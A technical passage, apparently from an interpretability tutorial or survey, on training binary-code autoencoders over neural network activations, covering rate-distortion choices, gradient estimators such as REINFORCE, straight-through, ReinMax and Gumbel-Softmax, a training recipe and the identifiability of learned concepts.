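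Concepts that occur together break the independence assumption. If two concepts always coincide, one bit can represent both with the sum of their vectors. This gives the same reconstruction error as two separate bits at half the rate, so optimizing the objective merges them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together.

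The inequality has no term for words or for the later layers of the target network. The objective keeps any feature that explains enough variance for its entropy, which could be the background colour of a photograph as easily as a smile. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same criticism of sparse autoencoders, arguing that squared error allocates capacity by distance in activation space and doesn't measure whether a given property can still be predicted from the reconstruction.

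Variance is also a poor guide to what the network uses. If one hidden unit's output is multiplied by 10 and the next layer's weights on that unit are divided by 10, the network's outputs don't change. But the unit now has 100 times the variance, and a bit that encodes it stays active up to a $\beta$ 100 times as high. The latent code could therefore lose a concept that has a large effect on the output just because the network stores it on a small scale.

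One response is to change what the code has to preserve. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) compresses a variable while preserving its causal control over an outcome. In three toy models, this produced the expected groupings, while the standard method, which preserves only predictive information, did not. The causal method does not yet handle continuous variables, such as hidden-layer activations.

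### Letting people choose the level of detail

Complexity also affects how finely a code distinguishes inputs, for instance whether it separates sparrows from finches or only birds from plants. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) trained models at many levels of complexity and asked people to choose among them. Their encoder maps an input to a vector and then samples an entry from a codebook, with entries closer to the vector more likely to be sampled. A decoder reconstructs the input from this entry, and a classifier uses the same entry to predict the input's label, so the training was supervised.

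Peng and colleagues used three image datasets: FashionMNIST (10 classes of clothing), CIFAR100 (100 classes of photographs), and iNaturalist (1,010 species). For the last two, the encoder's input was the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Once a model classified well, they gradually raised a penalty on the entropy of the encoder's choice of codebook entry until accuracy fell to chance, saving encoders along the way.

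This entropy penalty differs from the rate, which under a uniform prior falls as the encoder's entropy rises. The encoder is certain only where one entry is much nearer than all the others, which probably explains why neighbouring entries merged as the penalty increased. Penalising entropy gave better results than penalising the information in the code.

On FashionMNIST, the most complex encoders had separate entries for two kinds of handbag, while simple ones had a single entry for T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses. Peng and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen codes to sort the items into tops, shoes and other, with one labelled example per class. Accuracy rose as the entries merged, peaked at roughly 70 percent, and then fell. A variational autoencoder with Gaussian latent variables peaked at 40 percent.

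Sorting CIFAR100 into living and non-living things showed a similar peak, also at up to 70 percent. On iNaturalist, one of the simplest encoders had only two entries left, which corresponded closely to plants and animals. But simpler encoders were always worse at sorting CIFAR100 into its 20 official groups. Two of those groups contain vehicles, and there is no reason to expect compression to reproduce that division. Merging seems to depend on how similar the features are, and that similarity matches some human categories better than others.

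Two further results limit the case for compression. With 50 labelled examples per class, the most complex encoders did nearly as well as the best. Describing each input by two or four entries instead of one lowered the reconstruction error but worsened learning from few examples. A code of $K$ bits also describes each input by a combination, so it may have the same weakness.

In the user study, 80 people each chose which of four saved encoders best suited a given grouping of the clothes. Half judged encoders of the kind described above, and half judged an older kind, which samples a Gaussian vector and then takes the nearest codebook entry. Within each half, 20 people saw pictures of the codebook entries and 20 saw a plot of reconstruction error. When the grouping was tops, shoes and other, 11 of the 20 people who saw the new encoder's entries (55 percent) chose the best encoder, compared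 with 10 percent of people who saw error plots. Those who saw the older encoder's entries did not do significantly better than chance. For the other two groupings, the most complex encoder was the best choice, and people did well with either display. The main finding therefore rests on one type of encoder and one grouping of ten kinds of clothing. It suggests that people can recognise a suitable level of detail, but the participants didn't have to name any entry.

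Peng and colleagues left a single model with several levels of detail to future work. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders do roughly this, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) evaluates some of them on language models. The autoencoders' training loss sums the reconstruction losses from nested sets of features of increasing size, which encourages broad features to appear in the smallest set. The same loss could be applied to the first 8, 16 and 32 bits of a binary code. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) adds polysemanticity, the extent to which one latent variable responds to several unrelated things, to the trade-off between rate and error.

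### Description length

Another way to balance reconstruction against latent structure is to fix an acceptable error and look for the shortest description that achieves it. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a set of activations to a receiver, who gets the decoder once and then a code for each activation. If $A$ of $M$ features are active and each active feature's strength takes $B$ bits, a code needs at most about $A(B+\log_2 M)$ bits. Reducing $A$ usually requires a larger $M$, so the sparsest autoencoder doesn't necessarily give the shortest description.

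For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, a published autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits per token at seven bits of precision ($B=7$). Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision needs 5,376. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary would have one feature for every possible 128-token text. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula yields about 2,006. The published figure multiplies by the seven bits of precision instead of adding them. The autoencoder's description is still the shortest of the three, but the comparison favors it because the autoencoder reproduces only 93 percent of the variance, while the alternatives lose nothing.

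A binary code has no strengths to send, so its description length, with each bit compressed separately, is the sum of the bits' entropies. This sum is also the average rate of a certain encoder with learned priors. Fixing the error and minimising the rate therefore picks a point on the same curve as choosing $\beta$, but an error tolerance is easier to interpret. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow the tolerance to be defined as a change in the target network's loss when reconstructions replace the original activations. This is a better measure than squared error for studying what the network uses.

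A test of the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The shortest description came from features that looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. Sparser models learned features close to whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments.

Their analysis of feature splitting also applies to bits. Suppose two concepts are each present 10 percent of the time. A model can give each concept its own bit, or it can use three mutually exclusive bits for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-bit code always has fewer active bits on average, so a sparsity penalty favours it. If the concepts are independent, the three-bit code takes 0.95 bits of information to describe and the two-bit code takes 0.94, so description length favours the two-bit code. But if the concepts occur together 5 percent of the time,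 the three-bit code takes only 0.86 bits and the two-bit code still takes 0.94, so description length also favours splitting. Correlated concepts may therefore be encoded as combinations even when description length is the criterion.

A later test raises doubts about using a single direction to describe a concept. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders on the vision network DINOv3 with models that group directions into blocks, so that a concept can vary in several dimensions once it is present. The block models gave shorter descriptions, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. On synthetic data with known factors, blocks reproduced 93 to 97 percent of a factor's variance, compared with about 53 percent for a sparse autoencoder. If the concepts in other networks are similar, one bit can record that lighting is relevant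 to an image but not which direction the light comes from.

Short descriptions are also not necessarily useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that description length offers a principled way to choose dictionary size, but calls it an open question how to ensure that the features affect the network's behaviour. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and prior knowledge. A count of bits can't capture this. "Eyeglasses" and "exactly one of beard and moustache" may take the same number of bits to send, but people would find the first much easier to understand.

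### Choosing K, beta and sigma in practice

Since changing $\beta$ has the same effect as changing a fixed $\sigma^2$, it is simplest to fix the variance and vary $\beta$. If the variance is learned, the trade-off between reconstruction error and rate depends on the fit. As the bits explain more, $\sigma^2$ falls, which gives reconstruction error more weight and makes weaker concepts worth encoding despite the added rate.

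In a wide layer, the objective can favor using many bits. Suppose an activation has 2,000 entries, each with a variance of 1, and the model has explained half of the total variance, so the learned $\sigma^2$ is 0.5. At $\beta=1$, a concept with a frequency of 5 percent then needs to account for only about 0.01 percent of the total variance to be worth encoding. In practice, $K$ would limit the code, and no bits would go unused. A researcher who wants the objective to select among concepts needs a much larger $\beta$.

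The basic tool is a plot of reconstruction error against rate on held-out activations, with enough values of $\beta$ to show where bits stop carrying information. The plot can also include the target network's loss when it runs on the decoded activations, which shows whether the remaining error affects the network's performance. If the curve has a bend beyond which extra rate improves accuracy only slightly, that is a reasonable place to stop, but many curves have no clear bend.

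For each point on the curve, the number of active bits indicates whether $K$ is large enough. Increasing $K$ will probably reveal more structure if all the bits are active, but should change little if many are silent. The count should use each bit's information about $h$, not its average rate. *Discovering Influential Factors in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows that the average rate of a Gaussian latent variable is its information plus its mismatch with the prior, and the same holds for bits. A bit with a probability of 0.99 for every activation and a prior of 0.5 has a rate of 0.64 nats but carries no information. Even a correct count measures only how much of the code the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, for sparse autoencoders, establishing that active latent variables correspond to the network's own features requires further evaluation.

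Researchers should also run every setting with several random seeds, because two runs can reach the same error and rate with different bits. They should then match bits across runs by how often the bits agree on the same activations. A bit that appears in only one of five runs is weak evidence about the layer, even if it matches a label well.

Researchers should not use the final evaluation labels to choose $K$, $\beta$, $\sigma$ or the seed. With 10 values of $\beta$ and 5 seeds, picking the run that agrees best with the "eyeglasses" label means reporting the best of 50 attempts, and some of that agreement will be luck. Researchers can instead choose settings from the curve and the agreement between seeds, which need no labels. If they do use labels, they should set aside separate photographs for the evaluation, and preferably separate concepts too, because settings tuned to recover 20 particular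 concepts may suit those better than others.

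## Training through binary samples

Training improves the encoder and decoder gradually, using backpropagation to work out how each weight affects the objective. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives back through the calculation, so every step needs a useful derivative. The rate has one because its formula contains only the encoder's probabilities and the prior. Derivatives for the decoder's weights are also straightforward, since a code is just an input to the decoder. The difficulty is in passing derivatives from the reconstruction error back to the encoder, because that path runs through the sampled bits.

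One way to sample a bit is to draw a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and turn the bit on if $u>1-\pi$. With $\pi=0.7$ and $u=0.4$, the bit is on, because 0.4 is above 0.3. If training raises $\pi$ to 0.71, the threshold falls to 0.29 and the bit is still on. The sample changes from 0 to 1 only when $u$ lies between 0.29 and 0.30, which happens in 1 percent of draws. The derivative of the sample with respect to $\pi$ is therefore zero for almost every $u$, so the encoder gets no gradient from the reconstruction error.

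The average over many draws does vary with $\pi$. Let $f(z)=\ln p(h\mid z)$ be the reconstruction log-likelihood of a code. For a single bit, the average is $\pi f(1)+(1-\pi)f(0)$, and its derivative with respect to $\pi$ is $f(1)-f(0)$, the bit's effect on the reconstruction log-likelihood. With $K$ bits, the derivative for each bit is this difference averaged over the other bits. Measuring the differences by flipping every bit of a sampled code takes $K+1$ runs of the decoder, so most methods use alternatives that need less computation.

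Comparing the average at $\pi=0.70$ with the average at $\pi=0.71$ is a poor way to estimate the slope. *GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) explains that with independent samples, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the two probabilities approach each other. Using the same $u$ for both removes most of the noise, but 99 percent of the pairs are then identical. Arya and colleagues derive several standard estimators from different ways of pairing two samples and estimating the rare differences between them.

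### Exact gradients for a linear decoder

If the decoder is linear and the noise variance is fixed, no sampling is necessary. Let $w_k$ be the vector that bit $k$ adds to the reconstruction and $b$ the decoder's constant vector. Shao, Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders*, derive the expected squared error for a factorised encoder, which in the present notation is

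$$\mathbb E_q\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2=\Big\lVert h-b-\sum_k\pi_k w_k\Big\rVert^2+\sum_k\pi_k(1-\pi_k)\lVert w_k\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error from feeding the probabilities straight into the decoder. The second is the extra error from the randomness of the bits. In the earlier two-bit example, with encoder probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the terms are 0.10 and 0.52, which add up to the expected error of 0.62 found there. Without the second term, the encoder could use $\pi_k$ as a real number, with no penalty for values between 0 and 1.

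Shao and colleagues tested the exact gradient on MNIST images with 200 discrete latent variables. It reached a mean squared error of 6.10, compared with 7.67 for Gumbel-Softmax and 9.29 for the score-function estimator, both explained below. Its advantage is that it has no sampling noise, but the choice of training batch still adds noise. At one of three checkpoints, this batch noise was larger than the total noise of the Gumbel-Softmax model.

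The formula does not work for a deep decoder, so Shao and colleagues train a linear decoder alongside the deep one. They use the linear decoder's exact gradient to guide the encoder early in training, then shift to a sampling method. This improved the results of the sampling methods they tried, again on images.

### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, works for any decoder, including one with no derivatives. Jeffares and Liu derive it from the identity $\nabla q=q\,\nabla\ln q$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that samples can estimate. Let $a_k=\operatorname{logit}\pi_k=\ln\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k}$ be the number that the encoder outputs before the sigmoid. For a bit, the estimate is then

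$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_k}\mathbb E_q[f(z)]\approx f(z)\,(z_k-\pi_k).$$

This estimator is unbiased, so its average over samples equals the true gradient, but it can be extremely noisy. Suppose $\pi=0.7$, $f(1)=-101$ and $f(0)=-103$, where most of the 100 or so nats come from parts of the activation unrelated to this bit. The true gradient is $0.7\times0.3\times2=0.42$. The estimator returns $-30.3$ when the bit is on and $72.1$ when it is off, which gives the correct average of 0.42 but a standard deviation of about 47.

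The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from $f$, which doesn't change the average as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled bit. A baseline of $-102$ changes the two estimates to 0.3 and 0.7 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.18. The baseline can be a running average, the prediction of a small network, or the mean score of other codes sampled for the same activation. None of these removes the noise from the other bits in the code. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions. In the MNIST experiment of Shao and colleagues, the sampling variance of this estimator was 110 to 360 times that of Gumbel-Softmax.

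### Straight-through gradients and ReinMax

The straight-through estimator uses a hard bit in the forward pass and ignores the sampling step in the backward pass, as if the derivative of $z_k$ with respect to $\pi_k$ were 1:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_k}\mathbb E_q[f(z)]\approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}\,\pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

It needs only one decoder run and has low variance, but it is biased because it replaces the difference $f(1)-f(0)$ with the slope of $f$ at the sampled value. In the earlier two-bit example, the activation's first entry is 2.1, and turning on the first bit changes the reconstruction of that entry from 0 to 2. The true difference is 8.8. The slope is 16.8 when the bit is off and 0.8 when it is on, so with $\pi=0.9$ the average slope is only 2.4.

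The bias can also make training stop at the wrong $\pi$. If the activation's entry were 1.6, the average slope would reach zero at $\pi=0.8$, and the reconstruction term would stop raising $\pi$. The true difference is still 4.8 there, so the exact gradient would keep raising $\pi$ until the rate balanced it.

Some models drop the probabilities. In *Latent Bernoulli Autoencoder*, Fajtl, Argyriou and colleagues (2020) threshold each encoder output at zero and pass the gradient through the threshold unchanged. The rounding acts as noise during training, so they first apply a tanh function to limit the gradient. On CelebA, their 1,500 bits gave much more realistic reconstructions than 64 real numbers in a Gaussian variational autoencoder with the same architecture (the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, was 7.7 against 35.0). Their results show that training with hard bits is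 practical at this size, but the model has no prior and therefore no rate to limit how much information the code carries.

ReinMax reduces the straight-through bias by averaging the slopes at both ends. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes this as the trapezoidal rule for the area under a curve, where straight-through uses a single rectangle. In the example, the average of 16.8 and 0.8 is 8.8, the correct value. The rule is exact whenever $f$ is quadratic in each bit, as it is for a linear decoder with Gaussian noise. ReinMax needs only one sample because it reweights the slope at that sample, but the reweighting increases the variance. In one small model, its standard deviation was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through.

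Wang and Bui propose two ways to reduce this variance. ReinMax-Rao averages part of the estimate over 100 noise draws consistent with the sampled value. ReinMax-CV subtracts a correlated quantity and adds back an estimate of its average. They trained variational autoencoders on MNIST with six sizes of discrete code. The table gives the negative ELBO on test images, where lower is better.

| Code | Straight-through | Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | ReinMax | ReinMax-Rao | ReinMax-CV |
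|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables, 8 values each | 137.01 | 128.72 | 127.27 | **126.60** | 126.63 |
| 24 variables, 4 values each | 113.63 | 103.80 | **102.26** | 103.31 | 102.45 |
| 16 variables, 8 values each | 114.81 | 101.37 | 100.73 | 100.74 | **100.16** |
| 12 variables, 16 values each | 114.46 | 102.71 | 100.86 | **100.32** | 100.57 |
| 8 variables, 64 values each | 115.45 | 106.03 | 103.35 | **102.76** | 102.96 |
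| 30 variables, 10 values each | 136.45 | 101.74 | 100.80 | 101.01 | **100.49** |

One of the new estimators is best in five of the six rows, but it beats ReinMax by only 0.3 to 0.7. ReinMax beats plain straight-through by at least 9.7. ReinMax-CV also had an extra setting to tune, and the averaging makes both new methods about three times slower than the others.

These results come only from images of handwritten digits. None of the variables was binary, no target network was involved, and the ELBO doesn't measure whether a variable matches a concept. The results are a good reason to avoid plain straight-through gradients with a deep decoder, but the best of the three versions of ReinMax could easily be different on activations.

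### Relaxed bits and temperature

Instead of inventing a derivative for a hard bit, a relaxation replaces the bit with a number between 0 and 1 during training. Jang and colleagues call their version Gumbel-Softmax, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, introduced the same distribution independently. For a binary variable, it is

$$\tilde z=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}\pi+\operatorname{logit}u}{\tau}\right).$$

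The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the relaxed bits are to 0 or 1. With $\pi=0.7$ and $u=0.4$, the two logits are 0.85 and $-0.41$, which sum to 0.44. At $\tau=1$ the relaxed bit is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(0.44)=0.61$, and at $\tau=0.1$ it is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(4.4)=0.99$. Rounding gives a hard bit that is 1 with probability 0.7 at any temperature.

The next table shows several draws for $\pi=0.7$. The slope is the derivative of the relaxed bit with respect to $\operatorname{logit}\pi$.

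| $u$ | Hard bit | Relaxed, $\tau=1$ | Slope | Relaxed, $\tau=0.1$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.32 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At the low temperature, most draws have almost no slope and a few near the threshold have a large one, so the gradient has high variance. At the high temperature, the slopes vary less, but the decoder trains on values such as 0.52, which a hard code never produces. The gradient is unbiased for this relaxed model, but its bias for the binary model grows with the temperature.

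A common compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Jang and colleagues used $\tau=\max(0.5,\,e^{-rt})$, where $t$ counts training steps and $r$ was $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, so $\tau$ reached its floor of 0.5 after about 7,000 or 70,000 steps. For another task, they kept $\tau$ at 1 throughout. Maddison and colleagues did not find lowering the temperature important. Even at $\tau=0.5$, many relaxed samples are far from binary. When $\pi=0.5$, half of the samples fall between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 11 percent at $\tau=0.1$.

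Relaxation also changes the objective, because combining relaxed samples with the rate formula for hard bits no longer gives a lower bound on $\ln p(h)$. Maddison and colleagues therefore replace the probabilities in the rate with the densities of the relaxed variables. Jang and colleagues keep a discrete prior and accept that the training objective isn't a bound. Both evaluate their trained models with hard samples, which is the fair test. With 200 bits on MNIST, Jang and colleagues obtained a negative bound, where lower is better, of 105.0 from relaxed training, 109.7 from the best score-function method and 116.0 from straight-through. A hybrid with hard bits in the forward pass and relaxed gradients in the backward pass scored 111.5. In that experiment, relaxation still helped despite the mismatch between relaxed training samples and hard evaluation samples.

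If hard bits raise the reconstruction error, the decoder may not be adapted to exact zeros and ones, or the relaxed values may have carried information that rounding destroys. Freezing the encoder and retraining the decoder on hard bits distinguishes these causes, because retraining can fix only the first.

### Smoothing the model and searching over codes

The continuous companions that Rolfe adds to the bits give the reconstruction a true derivative. When a bit is on, its companion $\zeta$ has a density proportional to $e^{s\zeta}$ between 0 and 1, where $s$ sets the sharpness. One uniform draw produces both the bit and its companion:

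$$\zeta=\begin{cases}\dfrac1s\ln\!\left[\dfrac{u+\pi-1}{\pi}\,(e^{s}-1)+1\right] & \text{if } u\ge 1-\pi,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\pi=0.7$, $u=0.4$ and $s=3$, the companion is 0.44. It rises smoothly from zero as $\pi$ increases past the threshold, so backpropagation gives an unbiased gradient for the smoothed model. However, the decoder can receive nearly the same value for an "on" bit as for an "off" bit. At $s=3$, the companion of an active bit is below 0.5 in 18 percent of draws. A larger $s$ makes this rarer but concentrates the gradient in draws near the threshold, which raises its variance. Rolfe notes that letting $s$ go to infinity after training removes the companions and leaves only bits. The decoder then receives sharper inputs than it trained on, the same kind of mismatch that occurs with relaxed bits.

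Guiraud and colleagues train without encoder gradients by evolving a list of candidate codes for each data point. The algorithm picks parent codes with probability proportional to their fitness, copies them with a few random bits flipped, and keeps the fittest of the old and new codes. A code is fitter when the sum of its squared error and the prior's penalties for its active bits is lower, so fitness ranks codes in the same order as their true posterior probabilities. Replacing a listed code with a fitter one always raises the bound, so this step has no sampling noise. The bias comes from good codes that the search has not found. When a better explanation requires changing several bits at once, random flips may take a long time to reach it.

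The decoder still trains by ordinary gradients, with each listed code weighted by its probability. Guiraud and colleagues used 64 codes per data point to train on 100,000 image patches, and scaled the method to 1,000 latent variables with a small decoder. A language model can produce millions of activations, and each would need at least 64 decoder runs per pass through the data. Each new activation also needs its own search, which makes the method inconvenient for testing bits on new inputs.

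### Information hidden between zero and one

A relaxed value of 0.61 carries more information than "on", because it also depends on how far $\pi$ is from the threshold. Suppose a layer records whether a photograph is dark, medium or bright, and the encoder outputs logits of $-10$, 0 and 10. At $\tau=5$, the relaxed values lie around 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, and the decoder can distinguish them about 99 percent of the time. If the levels are equally common, the relaxed value conveys almost 1.10 nats. The rate formula for a hard bit with a uniform prior gives only 0.46 nats, because the middle level has $\pi=0.5$ and contributes nothing. After rounding, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every medium photograph.

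A researcher who names this bit "bright" would correctly name two of the levels, but the relaxed model's good reconstruction would depend on a third. Lower temperatures make the middle level harder to transmit. Using the relaxed densities in the rate, as Maddison and colleagues do, at least counts the information this level carries. Rolfe's companions don't have this problem, because once the bit is fixed, the companion's value is noise that carries no further information about $h$.

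Cunningham showed the same kind of hiding in a toy experiment, described in a post on the Alignment Forum. An autoencoder had to reproduce random strings of $2n$ binary digits using only $n$ real-valued latent variables. An extra loss pulled each latent variable towards one of the first $n$ digits, leaving the other $n$ without an assigned variable. The encoder kept each variable close to its assigned digit and encoded the unassigned digits in small variations around it. For example, a 1 might become 0.98 or 1.02, depending on a digit from the second half. Rounding the variables would therefore recover the first $n$ digits but lose the rest.

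Cunningham's remedy relies on different training runs producing different hiding schemes. He trained eight autoencoders separately and froze their decoders, then trained a new encoder from scratch with a randomly chosen decoder for each batch. The new encoder soon transmitted the labelled digits, on which all the decoders agreed. It mostly failed to transmit the others, and its error on them was consistently higher than the error from always guessing 0.5. The method still worked when fewer than 1 in 50 strings came with the extra loss.

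The experiment used random strings, not activations. Cunningham reports that several configurations failed, including ones with weak encoders. Stopping training early would have given the same result, since the labelled digits were learned first. He also warns that separate runs might learn the same hiding scheme, which would then pass the test. Cunningham's labels lined up the decoders automatically, but without labels a researcher would first have to match the bits across runs.

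Each hard bit is either zero or one, so the decoder receives at most $K$ bits of information. Combinations of bits can still carry information beyond the named concepts. Suppose each of 40 bits agrees with its named concept 95 percent of the time. The disagreements could be errors, or they could follow a pattern that the decoder has learned to use. A 5 percent disagreement rate leaves room for up to 0.29 bits of other information per bit, or about 11 bits across the code, enough to distinguish some 2,000 cases. A linear decoder limits this because each bit can only add its own fixed vector. With a deep decoder, researchers can check whether the full code predicts some unrelated property better than the true labels of the 40 concepts do.

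### A training recipe

The exact gradient is the obvious choice for a linear decoder. For a deep decoder, the recipe below uses relaxed bits and then retrains the decoder on hard bits, so that the final model cannot depend on values between zero and one. The recipe also records which bits are silent.

```
record activations h from the frozen target network
split them into training, validation and test sets
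rescale h; choose K, beta and sigma2

for each random seed:
    for each training batch:
        a    = encoder(h)
        pi   = sigmoid(a)
        rate = sum_k KL( Bernoulli(pi_k) || Bernoulli(rho_k) )

        if the decoder is linear:
            error = |h - b - sum_k pi_k w_k|^2
                  + sum_k pi_k (1 - pi_k) |w_k|^2
        else:
            draw u_k uniformly from (0, 1) for every bit
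            z     = sigmoid((a + logit(u)) / tau)
            error = |h - decoder(z)|^2
            lower tau towards its floor

        update encoder, decoder and rho to reduce
            error / (2 sigma2) + beta * rate

    if the decoder is deep:
        freeze the encoder
        retrain the decoder on hard samples z_k ~ Bernoulli(pi_k)

    on the validation set:
        compare the error from relaxed and hard bits
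        record the rate and the silent bits

match bits across seeds
set z_k = 1 where pi_k > 0.5, and keep these codes for naming
```

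## When the data determine the concepts

Two training runs may reach the same score with different bits because one of them trained badly, or because both sets of bits fit the activations equally well. A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters could have produced a given distribution of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) remarks that interpreting what a model has estimated seems futile without this property. If a binary code is not identifiable, a bit for something that has no name might replace the bit for "eyeglasses" without worsening the fit.

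### Two codes with the same score

Suppose a layer records two independent concepts, $a$ for "smiling" and $b$ for "eyeglasses", each present in half of the photographs. Let $c$ be $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is present. The activations use the two concept vectors from the earlier worked example, without noise.

| $a$ (smiling) | $b$ (eyeglasses) | $c$ (exactly one) | Activation |
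|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |

The code $(a,c)$ contains the same information as $(a,b)$, because $b$ equals $a$ XOR $c$. A flexible decoder can compute $b$ in its first layer, so the reconstruction error is the same. The rate is also the same, 1.39 nats, because $c$ is on half the time and is independent of $a$. As long as the encoder is deterministic, the two codes have exactly the same ELBO, and more data or longer training won't change that. A researcher who ended up with $(a,c)$ would find a good bit for "smiling" and another that agrees with "eyeglasses" on exactly half the photographs, which is no better than chance.

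There are 24 ways to relabel the four codes that two bits can form. Eight only reorder the bits or swap on with off, and the other 16 replace one of the concepts with $c$. With three bits there are 40,320 relabellings, and only 48 of them just reorder the bits or swap on with off. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) derives the general number for $K$ bits, $(2^K)!$, in a proof about binary latent profiles, and needs further conditions to reduce it.

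Extra conditions cannot remove the harmless relabellings. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) treats the order of the latent variables and the meaning of 0 and 1 as fundamental ambiguities. In a linear decoder, for example, we can swap a bit's on and off states by negating its vector, adding the original vector to the decoder's constant and changing the prior from $\rho_k$ to $1-\rho_k$. A bit that stood for "eyeglasses" then stands for "no eyeglasses", which is just as easy to name.

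### Linear decoders and rare concepts

A linear decoder rules out the XOR code, as it did for beards and moustaches. The four activations in the table form a parallelogram, in which the corner for "both" is the sum of the corners for "only smiling" and "only eyeglasses". A linear decoder with two bits always produces a parallelogram with codes (0, 0) and (1, 1) at opposite corners, so their activations must have the same sum as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For $(a,b)$ both sums are (2, 1). For $(a,c)$ they are (2, 0) and (2, 2), so no linear decoder can fit the activations exactly. Bit $c$ doesn't help the decoder at all, because the second entry of the activation averages 0.5 whether $c$ is on or off, and the squared error stays at 0.25, the same as with $a$ alone.

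The argument extends to $K$ bits if no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others. The noiseless activations are then the corners of a $K$-dimensional box, possibly a slanted one, and a linear map that takes this box onto itself can only reorder the bits or swap on with off.

Whether concepts add up like this depends on the target network, though, and choosing a linear decoder can't make them do so. A network trained to detect whether exactly one of two objects is present might well have a separate direction for $c$. If its layer had vectors for $a$ and $c$ but none for $b$, a linear decoder would return $a$ and $c$, which would correctly describe the layer.

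The rarity of concepts can also determine which code the model learns, even with a flexible decoder. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is present in 10 percent of photographs, their XOR, $c$, is on in 18 percent. It is on in 90 percent of the photographs with $a$ and in 10 percent of those without, so $a$ and $c$ are strongly dependent. With learned priors, the rate is $0.325+0.325=0.650$ nats for $(a,b)$ and $0.325+0.471=0.796$ nats for $(a,c)$. A factorised prior therefore adds about 0.15 nats per activation to the rate of the XOR code, which is the mutual information between $a$ and $c$.

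This advantage disappears if the priors are fixed at 0.5, because both codes then take 1.39 nats again. Even with learned priors, a concept that is present in half the inputs can still be replaced. If $b$ has a frequency of 0.5, then so does $c$, and $c$ is independent of $a$ however rare $a$ is.

### Correlated concepts

Human concepts are often far from independent. Suppose half the faces in a dataset are male and 20 percent have beards, all of them men. The dataset then contains three kinds of face (women, clean-shaven men and bearded men), and any one of three different pairs of bits can tell them apart.

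| Pair of bits | Rate in nats |
|---|---|
| "male" and "beard" | 1.19 |
| "male" and "clean-shaven man" | 1.30 |
| "beard" and "clean-shaven man" | 1.11 |

The pair of bits with the lowest rate has no bit for "male". A linear decoder can't correct this, because bearded women, the fourth corner of the parallelogram, never occur, and two bits with freely chosen vectors can fit any three points. The independence assumption that helped with rare concepts now makes the wrong code's rate 0.08 nats per activation lower. A prior that can represent the dependence, such as Rolfe's Boltzmann machine, would bring all three rates down to 1.03, which would remove the preference for the wrong pair without creating one for the right pair.

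Adding photographs of bearded women would help more, because that combination is missing from the data. Once all four combinations of two correlated concepts occur, a linear decoder can separate them, provided that the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the extra rate.

Other kinds of variation in the data can replace the assumption of independence. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) considers dependent latent variables that the same matrix mixes in several domains, with different scaling in each. It proves that the matrix can be recovered up to the order and scale of its columns. For a hidden layer, the domains could be different collections of photographs, but each concept would have to keep the same direction across collections while its strength changed.

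Class labels can serve the same purpose. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) trains a variational autoencoder on images and their labels. The method recovers the relevant concepts, which are continuous, up to order and scale if they are independent within each class, their distribution changes enough from class to class, and some regularity conditions hold. Without the part of the objective that conditions on the label, the model could mix the concepts linearly and predict the labels just as well.

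A binary example shows why this works. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each have a frequency of 0.1 in one class and 0.9 in another class of equal size, and are independent within each class. Over the whole dataset, both have a frequency of 0.5 and are strongly correlated. A single factorised prior then gives the intended code $(a,b)$ a rate of 1.39 nats and the XOR code $(a,c)$ a rate of only 1.16, so it favours the XOR code. With a separate prior for each class, the rates are 0.65 and 0.80, so the intended code has the lower rate. The target network's class labels are usually available, which makes this remedy easy to apply, but it requires concepts that are independent within each class.

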